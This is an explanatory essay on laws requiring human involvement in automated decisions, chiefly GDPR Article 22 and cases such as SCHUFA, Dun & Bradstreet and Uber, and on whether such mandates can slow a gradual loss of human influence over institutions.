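# Laws that require human involvement in automated decisions, and whether they can check gradual disempowerment

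## What a human-involvement law is

A human-involvement law requires a person to make, review, or be able to override a decision that a machine makes or prepares. Such laws exist in data protection, AI regulation and health law, and in much older rules on who may fly an airliner or certify a company's filings. Consumer credit is a simple case. Someone applies for a loan on a bank's website. A program reads her payment history, computes a score, compares it with a threshold and sends a refusal a few seconds later. Nobody at the bank has seen the application or needed to.

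Now suppose the law requires human involvement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described how this might work in a 1992 comment that Bygrave (2000) reproduces in *Minding the machine*. A lender could approve loans on the score alone, but if the score was negative, it might delay its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. An employee would then act as the reviewer, the person whom the law requires to take part in or oversee an automated decision. The applicant can explain to the reviewer that the missed payments date from a stay in hospital. The bank takes longer to decide and has to pay the reviewer, who may have to account for a refusal. The review does not guarantee the applicant a loan. On Bygrave's reading of the rule that the EU adopted in 1995, the lender must critically review the criteria behind the decision but need not change them. The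 rule also doesn't cover every automatic refusal. Bygrave thinks it excludes a bank's refusal to pay out cash from an empty account but covers a refusal based on an automated analysis of payment history, because that analysis judges the person.

### Augmentation and replacement

The bank can use its scoring system in two ways. Replacement is use of AI in which no person is needed for the work or the decision. Augmentation is use in which a person still does or decides part of the work. Left to itself, a bank will choose between them mostly on cost and quality, and where the machine is good enough and cheaper it will tend towards replacement. A mandate removes that option. The bank may keep the scoring system, but it must also pay for a person beside it, which makes the mandate a form of augmentation imposed by law. It changes staffing only where the bank would otherwise have done without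 the person. (A bank that meant to keep its loan officers anyway loses nothing, though the law may change what those officers have to do.)

Some mandates go further than augmentation and ban algorithms from certain decisions. A 2025 Texas law prohibits the use of algorithms in denying healthcare benefits, according to Khan (2026) in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, an overview of recent American bills. Augmentation can also be nominal. Khan uses the researchers Sarah Fox and Samantha Shorey's term "augmentation-washing" for the use of the word as a slogan that hides how far a technology degrades the work. Workers can lose skill, decision-making authority and eventually pay even if they all keep their jobs, so a law that only counts workers will not detect these losses.

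### The forms a mandate takes

Rinehart (2026), in *Human-by-Law*, identifies five roles that American law reserves for people. Licensing laws determine who may act. He considers these the strongest exclusion, since a machine cannot qualify for a licence, and estimates that around a fifth of jobs need formal certification. Licensing can also cover work that few people would think of as a profession. For example, a federal court in North Carolina upheld a state restriction that treats drone operators' maps and models as unlicensed surveying. Staffing rules determine who must be present, such as the two crew members on American freight trains (European countries have gone down to one) or the staff required by Rhode Island's rule of one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts. A third group determines who decides, so a doctor makes the final diagnosis even if an AI system has summarised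 all the evidence. A fourth determines who controls the machine, which is why airliners carry two pilots who may do little in ordinary flight. The last group determines who bears responsibility, so corporate officers certify filings and broker-dealers must supervise their trading algorithms.

Khan's overview covers newer bills, nearly all from the states, and sorts them by how substantial the human role is. "Simple human review" bills require the least. A 2025 Virginia law bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some human involvement, but specifies little else. Some versions only require companies to report whether a reviewer took part. Others lift the duty to disclose the use of AI once anyone has reviewed the document, so a glance is enough to avoid disclosure. "Worker-in-command" bills give workers the right to reject, modify and override AI output. One California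 bill on critical infrastructure would give them "unimpeded authority" to do so, and an earlier draft would also have banned performance metrics that push workers to accept the model's recommendation.

A third group gives more weight to the reviewer's own evaluation. Under another Californian bill, an employer's reviewer must compile independent evidence about an employee before the firm acts on an algorithm's recommendation to fire or promote them. The fourth group names functions that no machine may take over, which in an Illinois bill on nursing include triage, care plans and discharge decisions.

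One of these lists classifies laws by the role they protect and the other by how strong that role is, so the two can be combined fairly easily.

| Type of mandate | What the law demands | Rinehart's heading | Khan's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved work | Only a person may do the task; a machine may help at most | Who may act | Essential functions |
| Required presence | A person must be there, whatever they do | Who must be present | None |
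| Required decision | A machine may prepare the decision; a person must take or confirm it | Who decides | Simple human review; in stronger form, weight of worker evaluation |
| Required control | A machine may act; a person must be able to override or stop it | Who controls the machine | Worker-in-command |
| Required answerability | A particular person must answer for the result | Who bears responsibility | None |

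Real laws can fit more than one row. The airline pilot is an example of both presence and control, and many bills that require independent evaluation also grant a right to override. The bottom row differs from the others because a law can satisfy it by giving a person the blame and very little else. Khan cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which workers absorb responsibility for a system's failure. By contrast, a current Californian bill would shield healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

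Within each of the five types, laws also differ in whether the person acts by default or only on request. In the Commission's 1992 sketch, the lender studied every negative score. If a rule only lets applicants ask for a review, the machine's refusal stands for everyone who doesn't ask.

### In the loop and on the loop

People use "human in the loop" both for an officer who must approve each loan and for a supervisor who watches a screen while the loans go out. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by what causes the decision. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can prevent, modify or override them. On an established engineering scale of automation, the line falls between level five, where the computer carries out its suggestion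 if the human approves, and level six, where it gives the human a limited time to veto. A human who signs off on decisions is still in the loop however routine the sign-off becomes, provided that nothing takes effect without it.

At the bank, an officer who must countersign each refusal is a gate. A supervisor who sees refusals as the system produces them and can hold one back is a switch. A supervisor who reads the log every Friday is a slower switch, able to correct the next week's scoring but too late to help applicants already refused. Baum and Laux even count a manager who sets the system's limits in advance, if she can inspect the results and revise the limits later. Gates need staff time in proportion to the number of decisions, whereas one supervisor can, at least in theory, cover many thousands. A law that allows a switch will therefore keep far fewer people involved in decisions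 than a law that requires a gate.

A gate may not protect the applicant better than a switch. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on everything satisfies the definition of a gate but checks nothing, so a well-prepared supervisor with a switch might do more good. Baum and Laux read the wording of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, as requiring a gate. They read "human oversight" in the EU's AI Act as requiring a switch and someone who is prepared and able to use it.

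A person's role also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. The same officer can be a gate for the loan but have no part in producing the score that nearly settles it. It matters too whether she can still judge an application without the score. Baum and Laux distinguish a person who could have reached the same judgement independently from one whose judgement the system has partly formed. Their example of the latter is an intensive-care clinician who has learned to assess risk as a warning system does, and continues to do so even when overriding an alert. A loan officer who has worked with scored files for ten years may be in a similar position.

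### From the French act of 1978 to the GDPR

The ban on decisions made by machine alone dates from the 1970s, when a news report revealed that the French government planned to link all the data it held on each citizen through a single identifier, in a database called SAFARI. The scandal led to a data protection law. According to *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020), the government's 1976 bill barred fully automated decisions only in courts and public administration, and parliament extended the ban to private organisations.

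Under the resulting law, *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978*, a court may not base a judgement of human conduct on automatic processing that profiles the person, even as an aid. Other public bodies and private firms may not base such a decision *solely* on it. A separate section gives everyone the right to know and dispute the data and the logic used against them. The parliamentary report behind the act acknowledged that human decisions are fallible too, but warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". Its evidence came largely from the "crime coefficients" then used in the United States. Djeffal points out that the legislators were writing more about a distant scenario than about systems they faced at the time.

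Few countries followed. Spain and Portugal did in the early 1990s, but the Council of Europe's data protection treaty of 1981 left the subject out. The rule spread only with the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which every member state had to write into its own law. The Commission had first proposed a rule without exceptions, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, added them. Article 15 of the final text gave people a right not to be subject to a decision if four conditions held together:

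- there is a decision;
- it has legal effects for the person or significantly affects them;
- it rests solely on automated processing of data;
- the data serve to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

If any one of these conditions fails, the right disappears, which is why Bygrave likened it to a house of cards. The weakest condition was "solely". Bygrave argued, sensibly, that it should cover decisions issued in a person's name when nobody has actively assessed the machine's result, but the article did not say so. The article also let states frame the rule as a ban or only as a right to object. Belgium chose a ban, while Norway, which is outside the EU, chose a right, so an automated decision there can stand until someone invokes it.

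Article 15 was rarely enforced. FIDIS, a European research network on identity, reported that it had found no case law on the article, and the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, describes enforcement before the GDPR as scarce. It is hard to tell how much the drafting was to blame. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, attribute poor compliance with the Directive as a whole to its paltry fines. Bygrave also thought in 2000 that fully automated decisions of the relevant kind were still far from widespread, so the rule may have had little to apply to for some years.

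The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, reworked the old rule as Article 22 and brought much larger fines. It became enforceable in May 2018. During the negotiations, the European Parliament had wanted to restrict profiling based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and to require a human assessment with an explanation. That wording would probably have covered the loan officer who follows the score every time, but the final text kept "solely".

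### What the drafters wanted

The main aim of these laws is to protect dignity. In a later chapter, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave finds the same fear behind each generation of the rules, that machines will determine what happens to people. He also finds a wish that humans should take part in decisions about other humans and stay responsible for them. Concerns about machine error and discrimination are secondary. Contestability also recurs in the texts, from the French right to dispute the logic to the Directive's suggestion that a person should be able to put her point of view. In 1992, when the Commission proposed a rule whose main safeguard was a human decision-maker, it warned that a computer's result looks so objective that the decision-maker may give it "too much weight". This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny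 is called automation bias.

It is much less clear whether they also meant to preserve human influence over institutions. The Commission came near this in 1990, when it wrote that decisions taken on a person's "data shadow" alone would deprive her of "the capacity to influence decision-making processes" inside powerful public and private institutions. But it meant the applicant's influence on her own file, since it introduced the rule as protecting her interest in taking part in decisions important to her. The drafting history gives little sign that anyone asked whether banks and ministries would go on needing loan officers and clerks, or what would happen to everyone else if they stopped. The American bills have a different background. Unions see them as protection against job loss, which is closer to preserving human influence over institutions, though having a job is less than having a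 say in how an institution runs.

The wider concern is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as these come to need people less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people steer these systems in two ways. They do so explicitly, through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because economies and states that run on human labour and thought cannot neglect human needs for long without failing. This influence is harder to notice because it has always been present. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into others, but AI may become a substitute for people in nearly all cognitive work. Both kinds of influence would then weaken, even if no AI seized power. A human-involvement mandate bears mainly on the implicit kind, because it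 legally requires an organisation to use a person even where the work no longer needs one.

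## When GDPR Article 22 requires a human

Article 22 of the GDPR applies across industries, to banks, employers, online shops and most public bodies. Whether it requires a human depends on five questions, taken in order:

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Does the decision rest solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have legal effects for the person, or affect her in a similarly significant way?
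4. Does one of three exceptions apply?
5. If so, what safeguards does the organisation still owe her?

Article 22 applies only if the answer to all of the first three questions is "yes". In that case, the organisation may not fully automate the decision unless an exception applies. Even with an exception, it must have a human step in afterwards for anyone who asks.

Article 22 grants a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, and states could treat the equivalent right in the 1995 Directive as merely a right to object. The leading judgment on Article 22 is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. The court held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which binds an organisation even if nobody complains. It also listed only three conditions for Article 22 to apply. The Directive's fourth condition, on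 evaluating personal aspects, appears in similar words in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the GDPR's preamble.

### A decision that rests solely on a machine

The first condition is easy to meet. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly to include acts that have no legal force but still affect someone significantly. The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

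"Solely" is harder to interpret. The EU's data protection regulators, through their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, rejected the literal reading, under which one employee anywhere in the process would take a decision outside the article. Under the Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018), an organisation cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output and has no actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Meaningful involvement must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Working Party gives the example of a person who reviews what is in effect a recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding.

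Some parts of this test are much easier to check than others. A job description can show that the reviewer has authority, and training records may show that she is competent, but only someone who watches her work or studies a long run of her decisions can tell whether she considers the data. The Working Party asks organisations to use their data protection impact assessment, the risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data, to record how far and at what stage a human takes part in decisions. The first evidence therefore comes from the organisation itself, which has an interest in the answer. The test sets no minimum time per case and no minimum override rate (the share of machine outputs that reviewers change or reject). A bank whose staff change one refusal in a thousand can't tell from the guidance whether it complies.

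A reviewer with real authority may still not use it. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) considers a bank employee who decides on loans using an AI system's credit assessment. He thinks many of the discrimination risks are similar to those of a fully automatic decision. The employee may lack the time, context or skills to judge the individual case, or may follow the computer to limit her own responsibility.

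The third condition excludes trivial decisions. Legal effects include cancellation of a contract, denial of housing benefit and refusal of entry to a country. The Working Party lists decisions on credit, access to health services, jobs and university admission among those with similarly significant effects. It thinks most targeted advertising falls below the threshold, but repeatedly advertising high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might meet it. A personalised price could also qualify if it is high enough to prevent a person from buying the product or service.

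The Working Party admits that this threshold is hard to define precisely, and courts are still working out where it lies. According to CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU's top court to clarify rules*, a consumer association sued an Austrian online retailer whose automated scoring restricted how customers could pay. The Austrian court asked the CJEU whether refusing payment in instalments on the basis of a score "significantly affects" the customer. *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* (Westphal, November 2025) appears to report on the same case. A customer who is refused instalments can presumably still buy the goods by paying at once, so the answer could determine whether Article 22 covers many everyday refusals.

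### How the exceptions move the human

An organisation can still automate a decision that meets all three conditions if one of three exceptions applies. The decision must be necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law (for example, to detect fraud or tax evasion), or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

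The contract exception is the most flexible. The Working Party says that automation is not "necessary" if other effective and less intrusive means exist, but it accepts that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical. In its example, a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may use a machine to sift out the irrelevant ones. The case for the exception therefore gets stronger as the number of decisions grows, and automation is what lets firms handle so many. A firm that automated early and grew large may find it easier to show that automation is necessary than a small competitor whose staff still read every file.

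For decisions under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22 gives the person at least three rights: to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. For legally authorised decisions, the article leaves the safeguards to the authorising law, but the CJEU held that such a law must include at least the same three rights. A person can therefore request human intervention under every exception.

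A person who reviews automated decisions on request sees only the files of people who notice that a machine refused them, know that they can object, and do so. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applications a year and one refused applicant in fifty asks for a review. The bank then has to carry out 200 human assessments, instead of the 10,000 it would need if a person took part before every refusal. Each review need not be any worse. The Working Party wants someone with the authority and capability to change the result to assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything new that the applicant supplies. But the bank needs far fewer reviewers, and nobody looks at the other 9,800 refusals.

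Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, notes a similar pattern in the EU's Digital Services Act. Online platforms must involve qualified staff in handling complaints about removed content, which implies that they are allowed to automate everything before the complaint. Schwemer and Koivisto also doubt that lawmakers have worked out why human intervention makes an automated decision legitimate. The reason might be that the person corrects errors, or only that someone is there to answer for the result.

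Article 22 therefore requires a human to be involved before the decision only where no exception applies. In that case, the Working Party says the organisation can either abandon the plan or increase the human role until the decision is no longer solely automated.

### One loan application in three versions

The bank calculates its own score for the applicant from the earlier example, whose missed payments date from a hospital stay, and the score is too low. Refusing credit is a significant decision in every version of the case, so the result depends on what the bank's employee does.

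| | No human | A human who clicks | A human who reassesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The program sends the refusal | An employee sees the score and confirms it, as she always does | An employee reads the file, hears about the hospital and is free to approve the loan |
| Solely automated? | Yes | Yes, on the Working Party's test | No |
| Does the bank need an exception? | Yes | Yes | No |
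| What can the applicant demand under Article 22? | Human review, a hearing for her view, a way to contest | The same | Nothing further |

If no human were involved in the decision, the bank would probably rely on the exception for contracts or the one for consent. A small bank with thirty online applications a week would struggle to show that automation is necessary, because an employee could read the refusals in an afternoon. A large online lender has a better argument. If an exception applies, the refusal stands until the applicant asks for a review, and an employee doesn't have to consider the hospital stay before then.

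An employee who only clicks to approve the bank's automated decision does not change whether Article 22 applies, but her involvement may make it much harder for the applicant to invoke it. The applicant receives a letter with a person's name at the bottom and can't tell whether that person read the file. If the bank replies that a human took the decision and that Article 22 does not apply, the applicant would need evidence from inside the bank to prove otherwise.

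If an employee reassesses the case, Article 22 no longer applies to the decision. The applicant gets a real hearing before any refusal, but she has no right under Article 22 to a second one if the employee gets it wrong. She may also learn less, because the GDPR requires organisations to explain the logic involved "at least" for automated decisions, and the Working Party calls it only good practice to do the same for others. So a bank that involves people properly can owe its applicants fewer formal safeguards than one that involves nobody. That is defensible if the employee is careful, but the law has no separate check that the employee stays careful once the bank has classified the process as human.

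### When the score is the decision

Many lenders buy their scores from an agency, so one firm calculates the score and another refuses the loan, which complicates the test. SCHUFA, which supplies such scores in Germany, estimates how likely a person is to repay by assigning her to a group with similar characteristics. In the 2023 case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the CJEU.

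If only the lender took a decision, OQ would have no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score as a decision. It found the word "decision" wide enough to include the result of a calculation. The score was plainly the product of automated profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that an agency takes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". It reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would risk letting firms circumvent Article 22.

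The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) considered the step from score to decision the least obvious part of the judgment and noted that it relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concluded that human involvement at the bank made no difference because the humans followed the score almost every time. That describes the outcome fairly, but the CJEU applied the word "solely" to the making of the score, which involved no human, and did not ask whether the bank's staff were meaningfully involved. It treated the lender's habits only as evidence of how much the score affected people.

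The agency can no longer defend itself by pointing to a person at the bank who nominally makes the decision. The more reliably that person follows the score, the stronger the case that the score was the decision. A regulator can find evidence of this by comparing scores with refusals, which is easier than proving what a reviewer considered. In this respect, the judgment is stricter than the Working Party's test.

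The CJEU did not say, however, how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly". Refusing almost all low scorers is enough, but it is unclear whether refusing 70% of them would be. The court's argument about circumvention also assumed three parties. A bank that scores applicants itself holds the information those applicants need, so the Working Party's test would more naturally apply to its clerks.

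The judgment required SCHUFA to rely on an exception, but did not ban credit scoring. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German data protection law could supply that exception, and had serious doubts about it because it regulates the use of scores, not their production. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that SCHUFA would automatically be in breach if the provision failed. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the Austrian and Hamburg data protection authorities applied the judgment to credit and financial firms in 2025.

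Even where an exception is available, the ruling may not bring back a loan officer. The human intervention must come from the controller, the organisation that determines why and how the personal data are used. If the score is the decision, the controller seems to be the agency. Its employee can correct a score but cannot grant a loan, so an applicant with an accurate score and a good explanation for it might still need someone at the bank to consider that explanation.

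### Knowing what to contest

An applicant who wants to contest a score has to know how the agency arrived at it. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman, CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her little more than her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the agency provided nothing further and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. There was also evidence that the information she received was wrong, since it suggested, along with her score, that her credit standing was very good even though she had been refused the contract.

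The Vienna court that heard her next challenge appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose at least the mathematical formula, the personal data that went into it and the value assigned to CK for each factor. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency had applied the same rule throughout.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The right is mainly meant to let people state their view and contest the decision effectively. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies it, because neither is concise and intelligible. An agency that believes the information contains a trade secret must submit the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side, according to MLex's *Individuals must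 get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

The judgment concerns what the applicant may know, but the same information matters to whoever reviews her case. An employee at the phone company who sees only a score and a recommendation to decline is no better placed than CK was, and can't assess all the relevant data if the agency has most of it. A short, intelligible account of the main reasons would help the employee notice that a score rests on an old address or somebody else's debt. It probably wouldn't let the employee judge whether the model as a whole weighs such information sensibly.

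### If the machine is better than the reviewer

A reviewer who understands the score may still be worse than the machine at predicting who will repay. Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018), in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning*, argue that this makes the Working Party's test very difficult to satisfy. If the bank expects its system to outperform its employees, an employee who regularly disagrees with it will be arbitrary at best and may do harm. But if she never disagrees, she has no influence on the result, and the decision is solely automated. They conclude that systems expected to outperform people must always count as "solely" automated. Moving the human to a later stage does not solve this, because if the person who reviews a refusal on request only repeats the machine's answer, the applicant can challenge the reviewed decision on the same ground.

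This conclusion seems too strong, because someone can be less accurate than the machine on average and still be right when she disagrees with it. Suppose the system refuses 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 would in fact have repaid. A reviewer with the same data overturns 40 refusals more or less at random. On average, two of those 40 applicants will be among the 50, so she corrects two errors and makes 38 new ones. Now suppose that she overturns a refusal only when the applicant produces something the system never saw, such as a letter from the hospital, and that she is right in 30 cases out of 40. The number of errors falls from 50 to 30. If both kinds of error are equally costly, she improves the results whenever more than half of her changes are right, however badly she would do if she had to score all 1,000 people herself. (A bank may lose more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one,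 in which case it would want her to be right more often.)

On this view, a reviewer's input is meaningful when it adds information, as in the Working Party's example of a person who takes other factors into account. Veale and colleagues see their problem as a reason to design systems whose results people can add to. But the reviewer's contribution then depends on having information the system lacks. If the bank lets applicants upload letters and the system reads them as well as an employee would, most of those 30 corrections disappear. The bank would then have to employ someone who makes its decisions slightly worse, or accept that they are automated and find an exception.

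Another possible answer does not depend on the reviewer knowing more. Deciding whether to lend to someone involves more than predicting whether she will repay. An employee could accept that the applicant has a 15% chance of default and still think the bank should take the risk on someone who has been ill. Better predictions would not replace that judgement, which is close to what the drafters had in mind when they wanted people to take part in decisions about other people. But employees can act on it only if the bank gives them some discretion over whom to lend to, and a bank that has set its threshold to maximise profit has little reason to do so. The Working Party asks only that the reviewer be able to change the decision, and does not say on what grounds.

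Veale and colleagues also ask how a regulator, or the organisation itself, could tell whether human input is meaningful. They point to French law, which requires public authorities to tell people how much, and in what way, an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision. Such a statement could be compared with how often reviewers override the system, but a low override rate is ambiguous. It can occur when attentive reviewers check an accurate system, or when reviewers approve a poor system's decisions without checking them. To tell which is happening, someone has to re-examine a sample of the cases independently.

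## How courts and regulators have enforced Article 22

Enforcement of Article 22 usually starts when one person objects to one decision, although a regulator could also test a human reviewer by re-examining her past cases. The Future of Privacy Forum's 2022 review gathered more than 70 judgments, regulatory decisions and guidance documents on automated decisions. To judge whether a decision was solely automated, authorities looked at how the organisation actually worked, including how it trained its staff and who had to approve what. When they found that Article 22 did not apply, they often relied instead on the GDPR's general duties of lawfulness, fairness and transparency. Later cases mostly fit this pattern, and organisations have been penalised more often for explaining decisions badly than for failing to involve a person.

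### How a breach comes to light

A refused applicant first has to find out that the decision was automated. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, she can ask the organisation whether it made an automated decision about her and, if so, how the system reached it. If the answer is poor, she can complain to a data protection authority or sue. Usually, nobody asks the organisation what its reviewer did until then. The GDPR helps her at that point because it requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles.

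A person has a right to an explanation only if an automated decision was made about them, and often that is what they are trying to establish. In an Austrian case, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. He asked the credit agency for his data in April 2021 and complained to the data protection authority that July. The authority found partly in his favour in January 2022, and a court upheld its decision in November 2025. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, then set that judgment aside. The lower court had established that the company could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments when a score was too low, but not that it had refused this man anything, and the possibility alone was not enough. More than five years after his first request, it was still undecided whether the agency owed him an explanation.

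Germany's Federal Court of Justice also requires a concrete decision, but in October 2026 it made it easier to prove that a score led to one. According to the lawyer Beata Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), courts will presume that a SCHUFA score caused a refusal if the firm turned the customer down shortly after receiving it. The customer no longer needs the firm's internal papers to prove this. Hubrig still objects to the ruling, because people cannot find out how SCHUFA weighs its criteria until they have been refused a loan or a flat. No one has yet obtained an explanation under the new rule. According to Presse Augsburg's *Bundesgerichtshof hebt Urteil zu Schufa-Auskunftspflichten auf*, the court sent the cases back to the appeal court because findings were missing.

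The presumption helps when one firm calculates the score and another refuses the customer, but it helps much less when a bank does both and says an employee reassessed the file.

Even a successful request may not produce much detail. Extrajournal's *CRIF verteidigt seine Auskünfte vor dem VwGH mit Baker McKenzie* (2026) reports that Austria's highest administrative court ruled in March 2026 that credit agencies may withhold partial scores and model components if they would reveal protected methods. This is the account of CRIF, the agency that won the case, so it probably emphasises the limits on disclosure more than the duty to disclose.

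### What Uber's reviewers did

Courts have examined human reviewers in the most detail in a case about drivers whom Uber accused of fraud. Uber notified the drivers that it had deactivated their accounts, so they could no longer earn money through the app. Nobody from Uber spoke to them, according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of the case.

Uber argued before the Amsterdam District Court that people had made the decisions. It said that staff on its Operational Risk team investigated possible fraud that its software had flagged (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). The court accepted this defence in March 2021. In a related judgment that month, it ordered Ola, a similar ride-hailing company, to explain a fully automated decision. It was the first Dutch court to recognise a right to such an explanation.

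A month later, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate another group of drivers. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the court concluded that their dismissals could count as solely automated and should be annulled. But Uber had not appeared to defend the case, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would judge the risk team after hearing both sides.

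The Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard both sides and, on 4 April 2023, reached the opposite conclusion to the district court's March 2021 ruling. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the members of its risk team had, and it had not spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the court found the human review to be little more than symbolic. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, treats the ruling as guidance on what genuine human involvement should include.

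The two courts disagreed mainly about evidence. Nobody denied that the risk team existed, and the drivers could not show that its members approved the software's decisions without properly reviewing them. The appeal court did not require them to show this and instead expected Uber to explain what the team contributed. This is a big practical advantage for claimants, since only the employer has the files. It also gives employers a fairly clear idea of what to record: who reviewed each case, what that person knew, what the driver said in reply, and why the reviewer agreed with the software.

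A firm could produce such records without much thought. A conversation with the driver is harder to fake. If a pattern of cancelled trips looks like fraud, he might explain that his phone kept losing its connection.

The appeal court also treated several processes other than dismissals at Uber and Ola as automated decisions, including how the companies allocated rides, calculated prices and scored drivers' likelihood of committing fraud. These decisions happen far too often for a person to consider each one, so requiring prior human review for all of them would have changed how the platforms work. But the drivers had asked for information, and the court largely granted their requests (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). It also refused to let the companies cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

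Uber did not comply fully. Eurofound reports that in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties in the case of two drivers, from Portugal and the United Kingdom, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. The penalty was for withholding information from the drivers, so Uber could stop it growing by handing that information over, without changing the risk team.

The Dutch regulator also acted against Uber, fining it €10 million in December 2023 for transparency failures, some of which affected drivers who wanted to see their data. In *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, objected to guidance that Uber offered only in English and to replies that were not easily accessible. These faults matter because a driver who can't get his data will struggle to begin the sort of case that exposed the risk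 team.

### Italian delivery riders

In June 2021, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery firm Glovo, €2.6 million. The next month it fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million. Both companies used algorithms to manage riders, and riders ranked low could lose access to the better shifts. The Garante found that the companies had not properly put in place the safeguards that Article 22 requires when it permits automated decisions, including human intervention, and ordered them to do so.

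The Garante also found many other breaches, including failures to inform riders and to assess risks, so the fines cannot be attributed to the lack of human intervention alone. The orders left the automated ranking in place and gave riders a person to turn to afterwards. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million and again found fault with riders' access to human intervention, so the first fine and order had evidently not fixed the problem.

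### Refused credit cards in Hamburg

A financial company in Hamburg used a program to refuse credit cards to several customers who had good credit, with no person involved in the decisions. When the customers asked why, the company did not give them adequate information, and datenschutz notizen describes its replies as boilerplate. The city's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined the company €492,000 and announced the fine in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The commissioner had reduced the amount considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process. The company accepted the fine.

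The company was not penalised for having no employee read the applications, though this looks like an ideal case for requiring one. An employee might well have noticed that the customers' credit was good and asked what had gone wrong. The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, insisted that an organisation whose software decides about people must be able to explain the main reasons in a way they can understand, which the company could do by writing better letters.

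Berlin's authority had already fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain an automated credit card refusal, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. These are only two cases, but both regulators chose to punish the breach that was easier to prove. A regulator can see that an explanation is vague by reading it, but to show that no exception allowed the automation, it would have to argue about whether the bank needed to automate its handling of applications.

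The Austrian authority took the more ambitious route of objecting to the automation itself, five days before Hamburg announced its fine. An energy supplier had automatically rejected a customer because of a credit assessment by the agency KSV1870, and the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint for him in August 2024. The decision of the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) names both the agency and the supplier as respondents. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority found a breach of Article 22, restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose information. The authority could use the SCHUFA judgment to act against the agency as well as the supplier.

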